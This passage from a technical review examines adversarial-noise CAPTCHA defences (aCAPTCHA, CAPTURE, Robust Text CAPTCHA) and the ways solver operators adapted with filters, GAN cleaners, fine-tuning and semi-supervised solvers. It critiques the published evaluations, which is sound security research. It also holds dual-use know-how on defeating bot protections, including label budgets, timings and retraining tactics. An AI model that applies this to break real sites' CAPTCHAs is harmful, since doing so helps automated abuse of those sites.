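The adversarial-training results match the accuracy per digit raised to the fourth power, while the filter results match it raised to the sixth, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the effect of retraining. When the results are converted to accuracy per digit, LeNet with a smoothing filter and no retraining read 65 to 69% of the digits that the site had perturbed using MaxoutNet. Without a filter, LeNet read 68 to 73% after retraining that excluded MaxoutNet and 79 to 84% after retraining that included it. Most of the benefit of retraining over filtering therefore came from knowing the site's network. Shi and colleagues did not combine retraining with a smoothing filter.

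aCAPTCHA's developers argue that a real attacker would rarely know which methods and networks the site used, and that the attacker's home-made training images might look quite different from the site's. But they also released aCAPTCHA's source code and trained models, though a site could still keep its choice of network secret.

In the human trial, 125 volunteers, mostly aged 16 to 30, solved clean and perturbed CAPTCHAs. Their success rate fell from 92.8% to 88.0% on four-digit strings and from 87.2% to 82.2% on six-digit strings. Everyone did the clean strings first, so practice may have reduced the measured drop.

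aCAPTCHA also has a version for photographs. It changes pixels directly and continues for at least K rounds, even after the network has made a mistake. Its success depended heavily on the substitute model. ResNet50 recognised 63.8% of clean photographs, 10.1% when the site computed the saliency-map noise on NetInNet, and only 0.1% when the site used VGG. With L2 noise from GoogLeNet, ResNet50 recognised 26.2%, and 33.1% after smoothing. People matched the perturbed photographs about as well as the clean ones (79.2 to 81.6%, against 80.0%), but they saw noise computed on NetInNet. The trial therefore did not cover the VGG noise that gave the best protection. Shi and colleagues did not test retraining on photographs because it would have taken too much computing power.

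### Computing noise through a filter

A site can also account for the filter when it computes the noise, so that the noise survives filtering and still makes the network misread the image. Shi and colleagues considered this for text but rejected it because noise that survived both filtering and thresholding made their digits unreadable to people. Zhang and colleagues used this method on coloured four-character CAPTCHAs, and people could still read most of the easy ones.

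A Gaussian blur is easy to handle because each blurred pixel is a weighted average of original pixels, so the site can calculate how a change to any original pixel affects the network's answer. Thresholding is harder because almost every small change leaves the thresholded image the same. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, a pixel with brightness 0.85 becomes white, and it still becomes white if the site lowers it to 0.84. The gradient is therefore zero, so it doesn't show the site whether to make a pixel lighter or darker.

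Zhang and colleagues solve this problem by replacing the sudden step with a steep but smooth curve:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − τ)/ω)).

Here x is the pixel's brightness, τ = 0.8 is the threshold, and ω = 0.05 sets the steepness. The slope of the curve is s(1 − s)/ω, which is 5 at a brightness of 0.8, about 2.1 at 0.9 and about 0.05 at 0.5. The site can now use the gradient to find the pixels that a modest change can push across the threshold. The curve is used only in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and not in the forward pass, in which the network reads the image.

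The design also has to deal with solvers that read the characters in sequence. In the solver that Zhang and colleagues attacked, one network extracts features from the image and a second, recurrent network turns them into a row of 12 tokens, each of them a character or a blank. A decoder merges repeated tokens and then deletes the blanks, so "7 7 – 7 – 2 2 – – k k –" becomes "772k". Changing one token may achieve nothing, because the token next to it can stand for the same character. The site therefore assigns a wrong character wᵢ to each correct one and looks for the image x′ that minimises

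d(x, x′) + λ · Σᵢ max(0, maxⱼ≠wᵢ Fᵢⱼ(x′) − Fᵢ,wᵢ(x′)).

The first term, d, is the L2 distance from the clean image. Fᵢⱼ is the network's score for reading the i-th character as j. Each part of the sum drops to zero once the assigned wrong character outscores all the others, and λ sets how much distortion the site accepts to achieve this. One wrong character would make the solver fail, but Zhang and colleagues attack all four to be safe.

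The tests covered the full design and two reduced versions, with 500 CAPTCHAs per setting at three levels of difficulty. The solver blurred and thresholded every image. For comparison, 164 workers read 1,200 CAPTCHAs per setting.

| CAPTCHA | Reader | Clean | Noise ignores the sequence | Noise ignores preprocessing | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Solver | 100% | 95.6% | 68.4% | 0% |
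| Easy | People | 99% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Medium | Solver | 91% | 88% | 58% | 0% |
| Medium | People | 73% | 51% | 67% | 65% |
| Hard | Solver | 81% | 83% | 45% | 4% |
| Hard | People | 56% | 36% | 51% | 49% |

Noise computed against four separate single-character readers barely affected a solver that read the whole string. The full design stopped the solver almost completely, though the solver's 4% success rate on hard CAPTCHAs would still count as a break. Human accuracy fell by five to eight percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that the design does not make recognition harder for people.

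To make the noise transfer, the site computes it against an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores it averages. Noise that fools several networks at once is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Zhang and colleagues computed noise on three networks and tested it on a fourth, a small version of GoogLeNet. The fourth network solved 7 to 23% of the CAPTCHAs when the noise came from a single network and 3% when it came from all three. The 3% is 3 of 100 test images, so the true rate could be well above or below the 1.5% limit. All four networks had the same training data and differed only in the part that extracts features, so a real solver could resemble them much less.

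The attacker in these tests was weak. It trained on 20,000 CAPTCHAs, apparently all clean, and did not retrain on perturbed ones. It also used the two kinds of preprocessing that the site had included in its calculation. A solver's operator can choose a different threshold after seeing the image. On a white background, for example, noise that darkens a pixel from 1.0 to 0.7 turns it into ink at a threshold of 0.8, but a threshold of 0.5 makes it white again. Zhang and colleagues expected future solvers to adopt defences against adversarial noise. The group's journal version, *Robust CAPTCHAs Towards Malicious OCR* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), followed two years later.

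### CAPTURE: patches and decoy pictures

In *Capture the Bot*, Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020) considered ordinary perturbations too unreliable when transferred between models, so they used images that could be altered without limit. In their scheme, CAPTURE, the visitor sees nine pictures and selects those that show, for example, a real theatre curtain. Some of the others are decoys that only a neural network would take for a curtain.

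One kind of decoy is a colourful pattern that looks like nothing in particular to people. The site produces it with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a set of patterns, keeps those to which several networks give the highest score for "theatre curtain", mutates and combines them, and repeats. Hitaj and colleagues obtained usable decoys only by evolving a small network that draws the pattern. When they evolved the pixels directly, blurring or resizing the image spoiled the effect. Patterns computed using gradients stopped working when enlarged from 224 to 299 pixels across.

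The other technique is the adversarial patch, a small picture that the site pastes onto a photograph to draw a network's attention away from everything else. The site computes a patch p̂ that works in many positions:

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

The function A applies t, a rotation or change of size, to patch p and pastes it onto photograph x at location l, and ŷ is the wrong label that the patch is meant to produce. Because the site averages over many photographs, locations and transformations when it makes a patch, it can reuse the finished patch on new photographs. A CAPTURE challenge might put patches on flagpoles that make a network label them as hammers, and patches on other objects that make it label them as flagpoles.

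Hitaj and colleagues used six networks trained on ImageNet. They made 1,200 decoys and 1,200 patches, computing each on five of the networks and testing it on the sixth. The unrecognisable decoys fooled the sixth network about 70% of the time. The patches fooled it almost every time once they were about 60% as wide as the photograph, or 36% of its area. VGG16 and VGG19 have nearly the same design, so when one of them was the test network, the noise had been computed partly on a very similar network.

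Hitaj and colleagues write that CAPTURE cuts solvers' accuracy almost to zero, but they tested single images, not whole challenges. Their example challenge with theatre curtains has one real curtain and two unrecognisable decoys. If a bot avoids each decoy 30% of the time and recognises the curtain 80% of the time, it passes about 7% of such challenges (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). This assumes that the errors are independent and the bot makes no mistakes on the other six pictures. Patches should do better because their success rate is higher.

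The simulated attacker ran standard ImageNet classifiers and never trained on a decoy or a patched photograph. Hitaj and colleagues describe a smarter bot that would first separate the unrecognisable images from the real photographs, then classify only the photographs. They suggest perturbing the real photographs to disrupt the sorting, but they tested neither the bot nor this defence. Such a bot would be a serious threat, because the decoys look so unlike photographs and it would need no labels for the objects. A solver could also learn to find and cover patches.

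In a survey, 113 people attempted ten challenges each. Their success rate was 96.5% with unrecognisable images, 86% with patches and 92.3% with both. Many participants found the challenges easier than other image CAPTCHAs because they could dismiss the strange pictures at once. The survey included no clean version for comparison.

### Robust Text CAPTCHA and the one-in-a-million figure

Text noise can look very effective when it does not have to transfer to other solvers. Kwon, Yoon and Park (2020), in *Robust CAPTCHA Image Generation Enhanced with Adversarial Example Methods*, perturbed text CAPTCHAs from a Python library. A single fast-gradient step of ε = 0.15 reduced recognition to 0%, as did 50 smaller steps. DeepFool, which looks for a change just large enough to alter the label, left recognition at 45% after 150 iterations. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs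 Using Adversarial Examples*, object that this approach needs access to the solver's network.

The Robust Text CAPTCHA paper tested whether noise computed on ResNet50 would also fool five other networks. These solvers read 18 to 61% of characters correctly when the noise came from a single fast-gradient step, and 41 to 70% when it came from repeated steps. A solver that reads 61% of characters would read about 14% of four-character strings correctly. The same solvers read 2 to 8% of characters in Robust Text CAPTCHA.

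Robust Text CAPTCHA makes a challenge in two stages. First, the site overlays the correct character and a misleading one, keeping 90% of the correct character's pixels and 40% of the other's, so people see the correct one clearly and the other faintly. It places both on one of nine background pictures. In the second stage, the site uses VGG19 or ResNet50 to compute noise within an L∞ limit of 0.1.

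The noise is meant to work even if the image shifts slightly, because noise with this property tends to transfer better. Leaving out a similar average over scaled copies of the image, the site maximises

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y).

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weight wᵢⱼ is largest for small shifts. To calculate a gradient for every shift separately would take a long time. But a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image in much the same way as to the original, so the gradient for the shifted image is roughly the original gradient, shifted. The gradient of the whole sum then becomes

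Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · T₋ᵢ,₋ⱼ(∇ₓJ(x′, y)) = W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x′, y),

which is the ordinary gradient blurred with a bell-shaped filter W. One gradient and one blur replace all the separate calculations. The site takes ten steps in this way, carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and adds random offsets for variety.

Shao and colleagues trained their solvers on 2,750 characters with the same fonts and backgrounds, but without the ghost letters or the noise. They report a recognition rate below one in a million for every solver, though strictly this is true only of six-character strings. With four characters, six of the eleven solvers in their main results exceed that rate, including AlexNet, which solves 24 strings in a million.

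No solver attempted a whole string, either. Shao and colleagues measured accuracy on single characters and raised it to the fourth or sixth power to estimate the rate for whole strings. Their single-character rates match multiples of 1/271, so they apparently tested 271 characters, and LeNet's 2.95% would mean it read eight of them correctly. Sampling error alone puts LeNet's rate for four-character strings between about 3 in 100 million and 11 in a million. Random guessing among the 55 possible characters would succeed about once in nine million tries. The two commercial text-recognition services tested, from Baidu and Huawei, read only 19% and 4% of the clean characters, so their failure on perturbed ones is weak evidence that the noise works.

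All these rates are still far below 1.5%. To reach that limit on four-character strings, a solver has to read about 35% of the characters. Shao and colleagues tried three ways to improve the solvers, and none reached the limit, but each test gave the attacker only part of what a real operator could use.

In the test of adversarial training, half of each training batch consisted of ordinary fast-gradient examples, without ghost letters or smoothed noise. If the published settings use the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the training noise never exceeded 16, whereas Robust Text CAPTCHA allows 25.5. Four of the five retrained networks recognized 2 to 4% of the characters. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 7.0% to 17.7%, which raises its success rate on four-character strings about 40-fold, to one in a thousand. Shao and colleagues explain the scheme's resistance by saying that its images differ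 in nature from ordinary gradient attacks, which is also a reason to expect better results from a solver trained on images like the scheme's own.

Shao and colleagues tested 15 preprocessing filters from a standard image library, one at a time. A Gaussian blur raised DenseNet169's character accuracy from 6.3% to 17.7%, and a simpler blur raised GoogLeNet's from 2.2% to 10.3%. They did not test thresholding or train the solvers on filtered images. They also did not combine filtering with adversarial training, although each alone helped some solvers a good deal.

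The test of manual tagging comes closest to a real attack. Shao and colleagues trained new solvers on 1,000 labelled characters from their own generator, including its ghost letters and noise. They then replaced the background pictures and tested the solvers only on the new ones. LeNet and ResNet50 achieved the best results, recognising 21.6% and 17.1% of characters on the same new background. On other backgrounds, most solvers did little better than guessing.

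The researchers conclude that manual tagging is costly and that a site can defend itself by changing its backgrounds. The experiment does not support the first claim. Four of the six solvers read all their training characters correctly, but the researchers did not test them on new characters against the old backgrounds, which is what a solver's operator would face until the site changed them. They also did not run a control with clean characters on new backgrounds, so the failure may have little to do with adversarial noise. With so few examples, a solver can memorize the backgrounds. VGG19 failed to learn even its training set, reading only 1.85% of it correctly, which is the rate expected from guessing.

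The labels are also easy to get. A thousand characters make 250 four-character challenges, and workers in the human trial needed 8.5 seconds per challenge, so one person could label them all in about 35 minutes. Shao and colleagues have also published their code, which lets an operator generate any number of labelled characters on any background.

Another of their experiments suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the protection. When they left out the computed noise and kept the ghost letters, five solvers other than the substitute model read only 19 to 33% of characters, compared with 83 to 99% of clean ones. The site does not compute ghost letters against any network, but the solvers had never seen them in training. A solver's operator can change that by adding them to the training data.

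Workers solved 91.25% of 400 four-character challenges. Shao and colleagues compared this with 89.8% for ordinary CAPTCHAs in another study, but did not test an unperturbed version of their own.

| Scheme | Perturbation | Substitute model | Filters tested | Retraining tested | Human trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aCAPTCHA, text (Shi and colleagues) | Changes to high frequencies | LeNet, MaxoutNet or NetInNet | Nine with thresholding; later also dilation and closing | Yes, on images from the same methods, with and without the site's network | 125 people; 92.8% clean, 88.0% perturbed (four digits) |
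| aCAPTCHA, photographs (Shi and colleagues) | Changes to pixels for at least K rounds | NetInNet, GoogLeNet, VGG or ResNet50 | Nine | No | Same 125 people; 80.0% clean, 79.2 to 81.6% perturbed |
| *A blessing in disguise* (Zhang and colleagues) | Noise computed through blur and thresholding, against all four characters | Ensemble of three or four networks | Only the blur and thresholding used to compute the noise | No | 164 people; 99% clean, 94% perturbed (easy CAPTCHAs) |
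| CAPTURE (Hitaj and colleagues) | Patches and unrecognisable images | Ensemble of five ImageNet networks | Resizing and blurring, without published rates | No | 113 people; 86 to 96.5%, no clean version |
| Robust Text CAPTCHA (Shao and colleagues) | Ghost letters, varied backgrounds and smoothed noise | VGG19 or ResNet50 | 15, without thresholding | On ordinary fast-gradient examples, and on 1,000 of its own characters but only with new test backgrounds | 400 challenges; 91.25%, no clean version |

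## How solvers adapted, 2018 to 2023: cleaning images and retraining on few labels

Most researchers who proposed adversarial CAPTCHAs between 2018 and 2021 tested them on solvers that had not been trained on such images. A solver's operator can respond by cleaning each image before passing it to the solver, or by retraining the solver on the new images. In the same years, other researchers made both responses easier by training networks to strip lines and backgrounds from CAPTCHAs and by cutting the number of hand-labelled images a solver needs from millions to a few hundred. Most of them worked on ordinary text CAPTCHAs, though, and only some of their solvers were tested on adversarial noise.

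### What simple filters remove

Adversarial noise often varies sharply from one pixel to the next, while the strokes of a letter are usually several pixels wide. Simple filters use this difference in scale to remove the noise and keep the letter.

Thresholding works worst at the edges of letters, where most software draws grey pixels to smooth the outline. With a threshold of 0.5, an edge pixel of brightness 0.55 becomes black instead of white if the noise lowers it by 0.06.

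The result of a median filter depends on the size of the square. In a 3-by-3 square of white pixels, noise can blacken four of the nine and the middle value is still white. If it blackens a fifth, the filtered pixel turns black. The filter also erases a vertical line one pixel wide, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels. A 5-by-5 filter removes larger specks, but it also erases lines two pixels wide. The filter must be large enough to remove the noise but small enough to keep the strokes, and for some CAPTCHAs there is no such size.

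Shrinking an image can also remove noise. If the operator halves the width and height, each 2-by-2 block of pixels becomes one pixel with their average brightness. Noise that brightens two of the four by ε and darkens the other two by ε cancels out. If each pixel's change has a random sign, about half of the noise remains on average. If all four pixels change by the same amount in the same direction, all of the noise remains. Robust Text CAPTCHA blurs the gradient before applying it, which makes neighbouring pixels more likely to change in the same direction. Shrinking therefore probably removes less of its noise.

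JPEG compression divides an image into 8-by-8 blocks and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine check. It rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 60 and the weight in the clean image is 0. Noise that raises the weight to 25 disappears, because 25 rounds to 0, but noise that raises it to 35 is amplified to 60. Heavy compression also damages the edges of letters, which are partly made up of the same fine patterns.

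Alsuhibany (2023), in *A Survey on Adversarial Perturbations and Attacks on CAPTCHAs*, argues that noise added directly to pixels is easier to remove than noise added to an image's frequencies. The argument comes from the design of aCAPTCHA, whose own tests only partly support it, since a filter followed by thresholding restored some of the neural networks' accuracy.

The site can also plan for filters it knows about. Zhang and colleagues computed their noise through a blur and a threshold, and DeepCAPTCHA's noise survived nearly all seven filters its designers tried. Fixed filters are therefore most useful against a site that has not planned for them, or when the solver's operator can pick the filter after seeing the image.

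### Networks that learn what to remove

Filters had stopped working on many text CAPTCHAs even without adversarial noise. In *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas* (2020), Ye, Tang and colleagues tried three small filters on CAPTCHAs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which draws lines through its letters. The filters either left the lines in place or removed parts of the letters. Ye and colleagues replaced the filters with a network trained to turn a cluttered image into a clean one. They had published a first version of their solver in 2018.

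The cleaner is based on Pix2Pix, a general method for translating one kind of image into another. It needs pairs of images for training. Ye and colleagues generated 20,000 synthetic CAPTCHAs for each scheme, and drew each one both with and without the scheme's security features, such as lines, busy backgrounds and hollow letters. They then trained two networks against each other. A generator G tries to clean the cluttered image, and a discriminator D tries to tell the generator's results from images that were clean from the start. In simplified form, the training looks for the generator

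G* = arg min_G max_D [V(G, D) + λ · E‖y − G(x)‖₁].

In this formula, x is the cluttered image, y is the clean image of the same text, and G(x) is the generator's output. V measures how well the discriminator distinguishes clean images from generated ones. The last term adds up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness between y and G(x), and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the generator could pass the discriminator's test by producing a clean image of some other word. Training stops when the discriminator detects no more than 5% of the generated images.

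Ye and colleagues measured the effect of this approach by changing one step of the older solver from *A simple generic attack on text captchas*. They trained a network of the same design to separate the letters, used it in place of the solver's own method and left the rest unchanged. The success rate rose from 23.8% to 78.5% on Wikipedia's CAPTCHAs, from 9.4% to 70.5% on those of the Chinese web portal Sina, from 16.2% to 31% on Microsoft's and from 5% to 25% on Baidu's.

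A learned cleaner is harder for a site to plan for than a median filter, because the site doesn't know the cleaner's weights. But the operator also has a problem, since it needs pairs of clean and perturbed images. Lines and backgrounds are easy to imitate by eye. The pattern of adversarial noise depends on the site's substitute model, which the operator may not have. An operator who knows the general method could compute similar noise on another network, and the cleaner would then have to generalise from one to the other. (Cleaners based on diffusion models, which came later, can learn from clean images alone.)

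Ye and colleagues write that their cleaner effectively removes the noise of DeepCAPTCHA and aCAPTCHA because it is often visible to people, but they give no success rates. The claim is weakest for DeepCAPTCHA, which uses photographs, because all their published tests are on letters and digits.

### Retraining when the success rate drops

An operator who retrains a solver does not have to remove the noise. The usual method is fine-tuning, which adjusts the existing network's weights on a small set of new images. Na, Park and colleagues (2020), in *CAPTCHAs Are Still in Danger*, built a solver this way to get past adversarial CAPTCHAs. The operator retrains it whenever its accuracy drops, using incremental learning, which adds new knowledge to a trained network with a small amount of data instead of training a new network from scratch.

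*A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes one round of the process. When the solver gives a wrong answer, a person labels several of the most recent challenges, and the operator fine-tunes the solver on them. Na and colleagues used the method to bypass two existing defences, one for text CAPTCHAs and one for image CAPTCHAs.

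The toy model with one strong feature and 100 weak ones helps to explain why a small amount of retraining can go a long way. For an image with the label +1, the site's noise changed each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.15, and the model gave the wrong answer. But the noise does the same thing to every image with that label. The weak features therefore still indicate the label, only with the opposite sign. An operator who retrains on these images could end up with a weight of −0.1 for each weak feature, where it used to be 0.1. The score is then

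1 × 0.75 + 100 × (−0.1 × −0.15) = 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25,

which is higher than the score of 2 that the original model gave a clean image. As long as the site keeps its method and its substitute model, its noise can turn into a clue.

The new weights have a weakness of their own. If the site computes fresh noise against them, it raises each weak feature from 0.1 to 0.35, and the score becomes

1 × 0.75 + 100 × (−0.1 × 0.35) = 0.75 − 3.5 = −2.75.

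The retrained model is also useless on clean images, where its score is exactly 0, so the operator has to mix clean images into the training set. A real network has far more features than this model and will not simply reverse its weights, but the calculation agrees with DeepCAPTCHA's retraining test, in which retrained networks recognized some photographs with old noise and none with fresh noise.

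The main argument DeepCAPTCHA's designers made against retraining was the cost of labels. Na and colleagues' result weakens that argument, because the cost hardly matters if a small set of labels is enough. A solver's operator can also count on getting labels, since a CAPTCHA is useful only if people can read it. However, getting past existing defences is easier than keeping up with a site that computes new noise after every round.

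Alsuhibany observes that most attacks on adversarial CAPTCHAs rely on samples downloaded from the system itself, and recommends researching ways to prevent this. Blocking downloads could slow an attacker down, but a site has to show its challenges to every visitor it has not yet identified as a program.

Retraining on perturbed images has remained the standard remedy. In 2026, Salman and Bicakci used noise to reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 0.0%, but they note that such a classifier could recover if fine-tuned on perturbed images with correct labels.

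### From millions of labels to a few hundred

Google's 2013 network needed millions of labelled images, and a site could have made them useless by changing its CAPTCHA design. Ye and colleagues cut the requirement to 500 labelled images per scheme by generating most of the training images themselves.

Their generator has two parts. The first draws random strings with adjustable settings such as font, rotation, overlap and lines. The second changes the result pixel by pixel to make it look more like the site's own images. A discriminator compares the synthetic images with the 500 real ones, and the search for better settings continues until the discriminator detects fewer than 5% of the synthetic ones. The generator can then produce a million images with known answers in less than an hour.

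Ye and colleagues trained a basic solver for each scheme on 200,000 synthetic images and fine-tuned it on the same 500 real ones. Fine-tuning usually leaves the early layers of a network, which detect simple shapes, unchanged and adjusts only the later ones. These solvers did best when fine-tuning left only the first one or two of five convolutional layers unchanged. The table gives success rates on 1,000 real challenges for six of the 11 schemes.

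| Scheme | Synthetic images only | After fine-tuning on 500 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Sohu | 83% | 92% |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 36.6% | 69.6% |
| Weibo | 4.7% | 44% |
| Baidu | 6% | 34% |
| Google | 0% | 3% |

For some schemes, the solver learned very little from the synthetic images and gained most of its accuracy from the 500 real ones. It read Google's scheme poorly because the generator could not imitate the distorted, overlapping letters closely enough. Ye and colleagues raised its success rate there from 3% to 5.1% by correcting misread letters in common English prefixes and suffixes, which appeared in Google's strings more often than chance would predict. Their success rates for all the schemes may be somewhat too high, because they kept only images on which three people had agreed about the answer, which probably removed some of the hardest challenges.

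The number of labels needed determines how quickly an operator can respond to a new design. Ye and colleagues collected 500 challenges in at most 30 minutes, and one person labelled them in less than two hours. Fine-tuning took under five minutes. If an operator could keep the rest of the solver, a full round would take about two and a half hours. If the new design also required a new generator and a new cleaner, training them would add another two days. Below 400 labels, the success rate dropped sharply for most schemes.

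Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *An End-to-End Attack on Text-based CAPTCHAs*, similarly trained their solver first on synthetic images and then on a few real ones. They added active learning, in which the operator labels the images likely to improve the solver most. Their solver reached 75.4% on the scheme of the Chinese company Tencent, but only 33.8% on Microsoft's two-line scheme after fine-tuning on 500 real images. Microsoft's decorative fonts and strong distortion made the real images very different from the synthetic ones, and 500 labeled images were too few to make up for the difference.

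Unlabelled images offered a way around this gap, because they come from the real site and cost almost nothing to collect. In 2022, Deng, Zhao and colleagues, in *3E-Solver*, trained a solver on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled challenges per scheme. They used two copies of the same network, a student and a teacher:

1. The student learns from the labelled images in the usual way.
2. For each unlabelled image, the program makes a slightly distorted copy and a strongly distorted one.
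3. The teacher reads the slightly distorted copy. If its confidence is at least 0.95, the program treats the reading as the correct answer and trains the student to give the same answer for the strongly distorted copy.
4. If the teacher is less certain, the program can still train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The minimum confidence for this is 0.3 for Google's scheme and 0.6 for the others.
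5. After each step, the teacher's weights θ′ move a little towards the student's weights θ, following θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, with α usually set to 0.999.

The student's total loss is L = Lₛ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where Lₛ is the loss on labelled images, L₁ is the loss on the confident readings from step 3, and L₂ measures the mismatch with the teacher's probabilities. Deng and colleagues set λ₁ to 2 and raised λ₂ gradually from 0 to 100, so the student relied more on the teacher's probabilities later in training.

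The solver's success rates ranged from 76.4% on Google's scheme to 99.4% on that of Ganji, a Chinese classified-ads website. With the same 500 labels, adding all 5,000 unlabelled images raised the success rate from 22.4% to 76.4% on Google's scheme, from 45.1% to 96.4% on Microsoft's, and from 62.7% to 90.4% on that of Yandex, the Russian search engine.

GeeSolver, which followed in 2023, learns from unlabelled images in two ways. First, its training program cuts each image into 140 patches, hides 60% of them at random and trains a network to fill in the missing parts, which requires it to infer whole letters from fragments. Its developers then froze this part of the solver and trained a second part to name the letters, using 500 labelled images and, for the unlabelled ones, the same kind of pseudo-answers as in 3E-Solver. Success rates on eight schemes were between 90.73% and 99.73%. On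 the Google images that Ye and colleagues had collected, GeeSolver reached 82.92% with 500 labels, while their own solver had reached 3%. Labels beyond about 200 made little difference. With only 100, the success rate fell steeply, and on Microsoft's scheme it came close to zero.

| Solver | Labelled real images | Main additional training images | Google's scheme | Microsoft's scheme | Tested on adversarial noise |
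|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 500 | 200,000 synthetic | 3% | 69.6% | Yes, on their own noise, without retraining |
| 3E-Solver (Deng and colleagues) | 500 | 5,000 unlabelled | 76.4% | 96.4% | No |
| GeeSolver | 500 | 5,000 unlabelled | 90.73% | 97.41% | No |

(The solvers in this table did not all read the same test images.)

The tests of the two most accurate solvers therefore covered distortion, hollow letters and crowding, but not noise computed to mislead them. Such noise could interfere with the way they use unlabelled images. Deng and colleagues' method depends on confident readings being mostly correct, and adversarial noise can make a network both wrong and confident. On the fast-gradient digits of 2014, a network gave wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, above the 0.95 threshold in step 3. If the teacher made such confident mistakes, the student would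 learn them. If the 500 labelled images carried the same noise, the teacher might learn to read noisy images correctly before its mistakes did much harm. The code for 3E-Solver is public, so an experiment on perturbed images could settle the question.

GeeSolver's first stage uses no labels, so confident but wrong predictions cannot distort its training. But this stage learns to reconstruct the image it is given, so on a perturbed image it would also learn to reconstruct some of the noise.

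### The protective noise of Ye and colleagues

After breaking all the schemes they tested, Ye and colleagues proposed adversarial noise to protect them. They preferred noise that people cannot see because they thought it would be less of a nuisance and make a cleaner harder to train. According to Xu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues had instead argued that noise people can see but tolerate is safer, because larger changes are harder to remove and easier to find. Ye and colleagues' reasoning is open to doubt, since a cleaner works on pixel values and can learn to correct changes too small for people to notice. Its success depends more on how regular the noise is and whether the operator has suitable training pairs than on whether people can see the noise.

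Their system first finds the parts of an image that matter most for recognition by adding random noise to one small area at a time and checking whether the networks misread the text. It then computes perturbations for those parts only, varying the scale of these areas at random so that the noise transfers better. Finally, it tests the result on six solvers with different designs. If any solver still reads the text correctly, the system tries again. After three seconds, it stops and uses the version that fooled the most solvers.

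Ye and colleagues tested this system on 1,000 challenges from the Chinese portal Sohu, whose scheme their own solver had broken most easily. The noise greatly reduced the success rate, but the test used the same six solvers that the system uses to check each image before releasing it. The result is therefore a best case for the site, which in practice would not have an attacker's solver to check against.

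Ye and colleagues also report no test with a retrained solver. Their attack on a new scheme starts with 500 labelled examples of that scheme, but they did not give the solver any examples with the protective noise. If they had, the cleaner and the solver might both have adapted. They concede that an attacker can switch to a kind of network the site did not target, and they expect their protection to weaken as new network designs appear. They advise the security community to reconsider whether to use text CAPTCHAs at all.

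### Unfamiliar designs without adversarial noise

A solver can fail on perturbed images simply because they look unlike its training images. For *The Matter of Captchas*, Ousat, Schafir and colleagues collected more than 15,000 images from 20 text schemes and analysed 14 open-source solvers. Most of the solvers did well on the schemes they had been trained for, but they often failed on unfamiliar schemes, even when the CAPTCHAs were simple. Ousat and colleagues also found that they could build working solvers with a suitable training method and dataset, and that the dataset did not need to be large. They included four known cracking methods in their final set of tools and identified over 3,000 websites with solvable CAPTCHAs.

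If a new scheme combines new fonts and backgrounds with adversarial noise, an old solver may fail because of the fonts rather than the noise. A fair test would compare three solvers on the perturbed images: one never trained on the scheme, one trained on its clean images, and one trained on its perturbed images. The gap between the first two shows the effect of unfamiliarity. The second solver's drop in accuracy from clean to perturbed images shows the effect of the noise, and the third solver's results show how much of that effect remains after retraining. Many of the proposals from 2018 to 2021 tested only the second kind of solver. The solvers in Robust Text CAPTCHA were between the first and second kinds, because they were trained on the scheme's fonts and backgrounds but not its ghost letters.

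Backgrounds can also make a solver fail, but published results differ on how much. In a study with 20 participants, Ye and colleagues found that their solver read 96% of one type of synthetic CAPTCHA with a complex background, while people read 91%. They suggested that designers might drop such backgrounds, which people disliked and which hardly slowed the solver. But GeeSolver's developers found that unpredictable backgrounds hurt their solver more than all the other security features they tried combined. When they added such backgrounds to Google's scheme, the solver's success rate fell from 90.7% to 3%.

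The difference probably comes from how much the backgrounds vary. The cleaner in the first study was trained on synthetic images with the same kinds of clutter, so it could remove them. When backgrounds are unpredictable, much of the training in GeeSolver's first stage goes into reconstructing meaningless clutter, and the model learns less about the letters. This result is useful to a site because the clutter is not computed against any network, so the protection does not depend on transfer. But a 3% success rate is still above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues call a scheme broken, and the developers tested only GeeSolver. A solver with a cleaner, or one that does not learn by filling in gaps, might do better.

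### Choosing a solver that transferred noise affects less

An operator can also look for a network on which the site's noise has little effect to begin with. The simplest approach is to switch to a different design. When Ye and colleagues tried ResNet, Inception and VGG in place of their small LeNet-based solver, success on ordinary text CAPTCHAs changed little. They chose LeNet because it was the fastest and needed the fewest images for fine-tuning.

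Switching helps only if the new network makes different mistakes. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with one synthetic Baidu CAPTCHA, "LMGW", to which they applied five different perturbations. All six solvers read the clean image correctly. One perturbation fooled all six, but each of the other four left at least one solver that still read the text:

| Perturbation | Solvers that still read "LMGW" |
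|---|---|
| First | VGG |
| Second | ResNet18 |
| Third | LeNet-based solver, VGG |
| Fourth | LeNet-based solver |
| Fifth | None |

Five of the 30 readings of perturbed images were correct, or 17%. That rate would be more than enough for an operator, but it comes from a single image that Ye and colleagues chose to show how noise can fail to transfer, so it is weak evidence of average rates. They also found that small changes to a network, such as a different number of layers or neurons, made little difference against their full protective system, and that deeper networks did not do much better. An operator would therefore need a different kind of network.

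A simple vote among several networks may not work. In the same example, a majority of the six solvers would not have chosen the correct string in any of the five cases. Under the first perturbation, only VGG reads the first letter as L, while two solvers read N and two read I. Under the second, four solvers read the second letter as W, so W would win the vote even though ResNet18 has the right answer. Under the third, the vote is tied on two letters. The networks make many of the same mistakes, and the operator cannot know in advance which of them is right.

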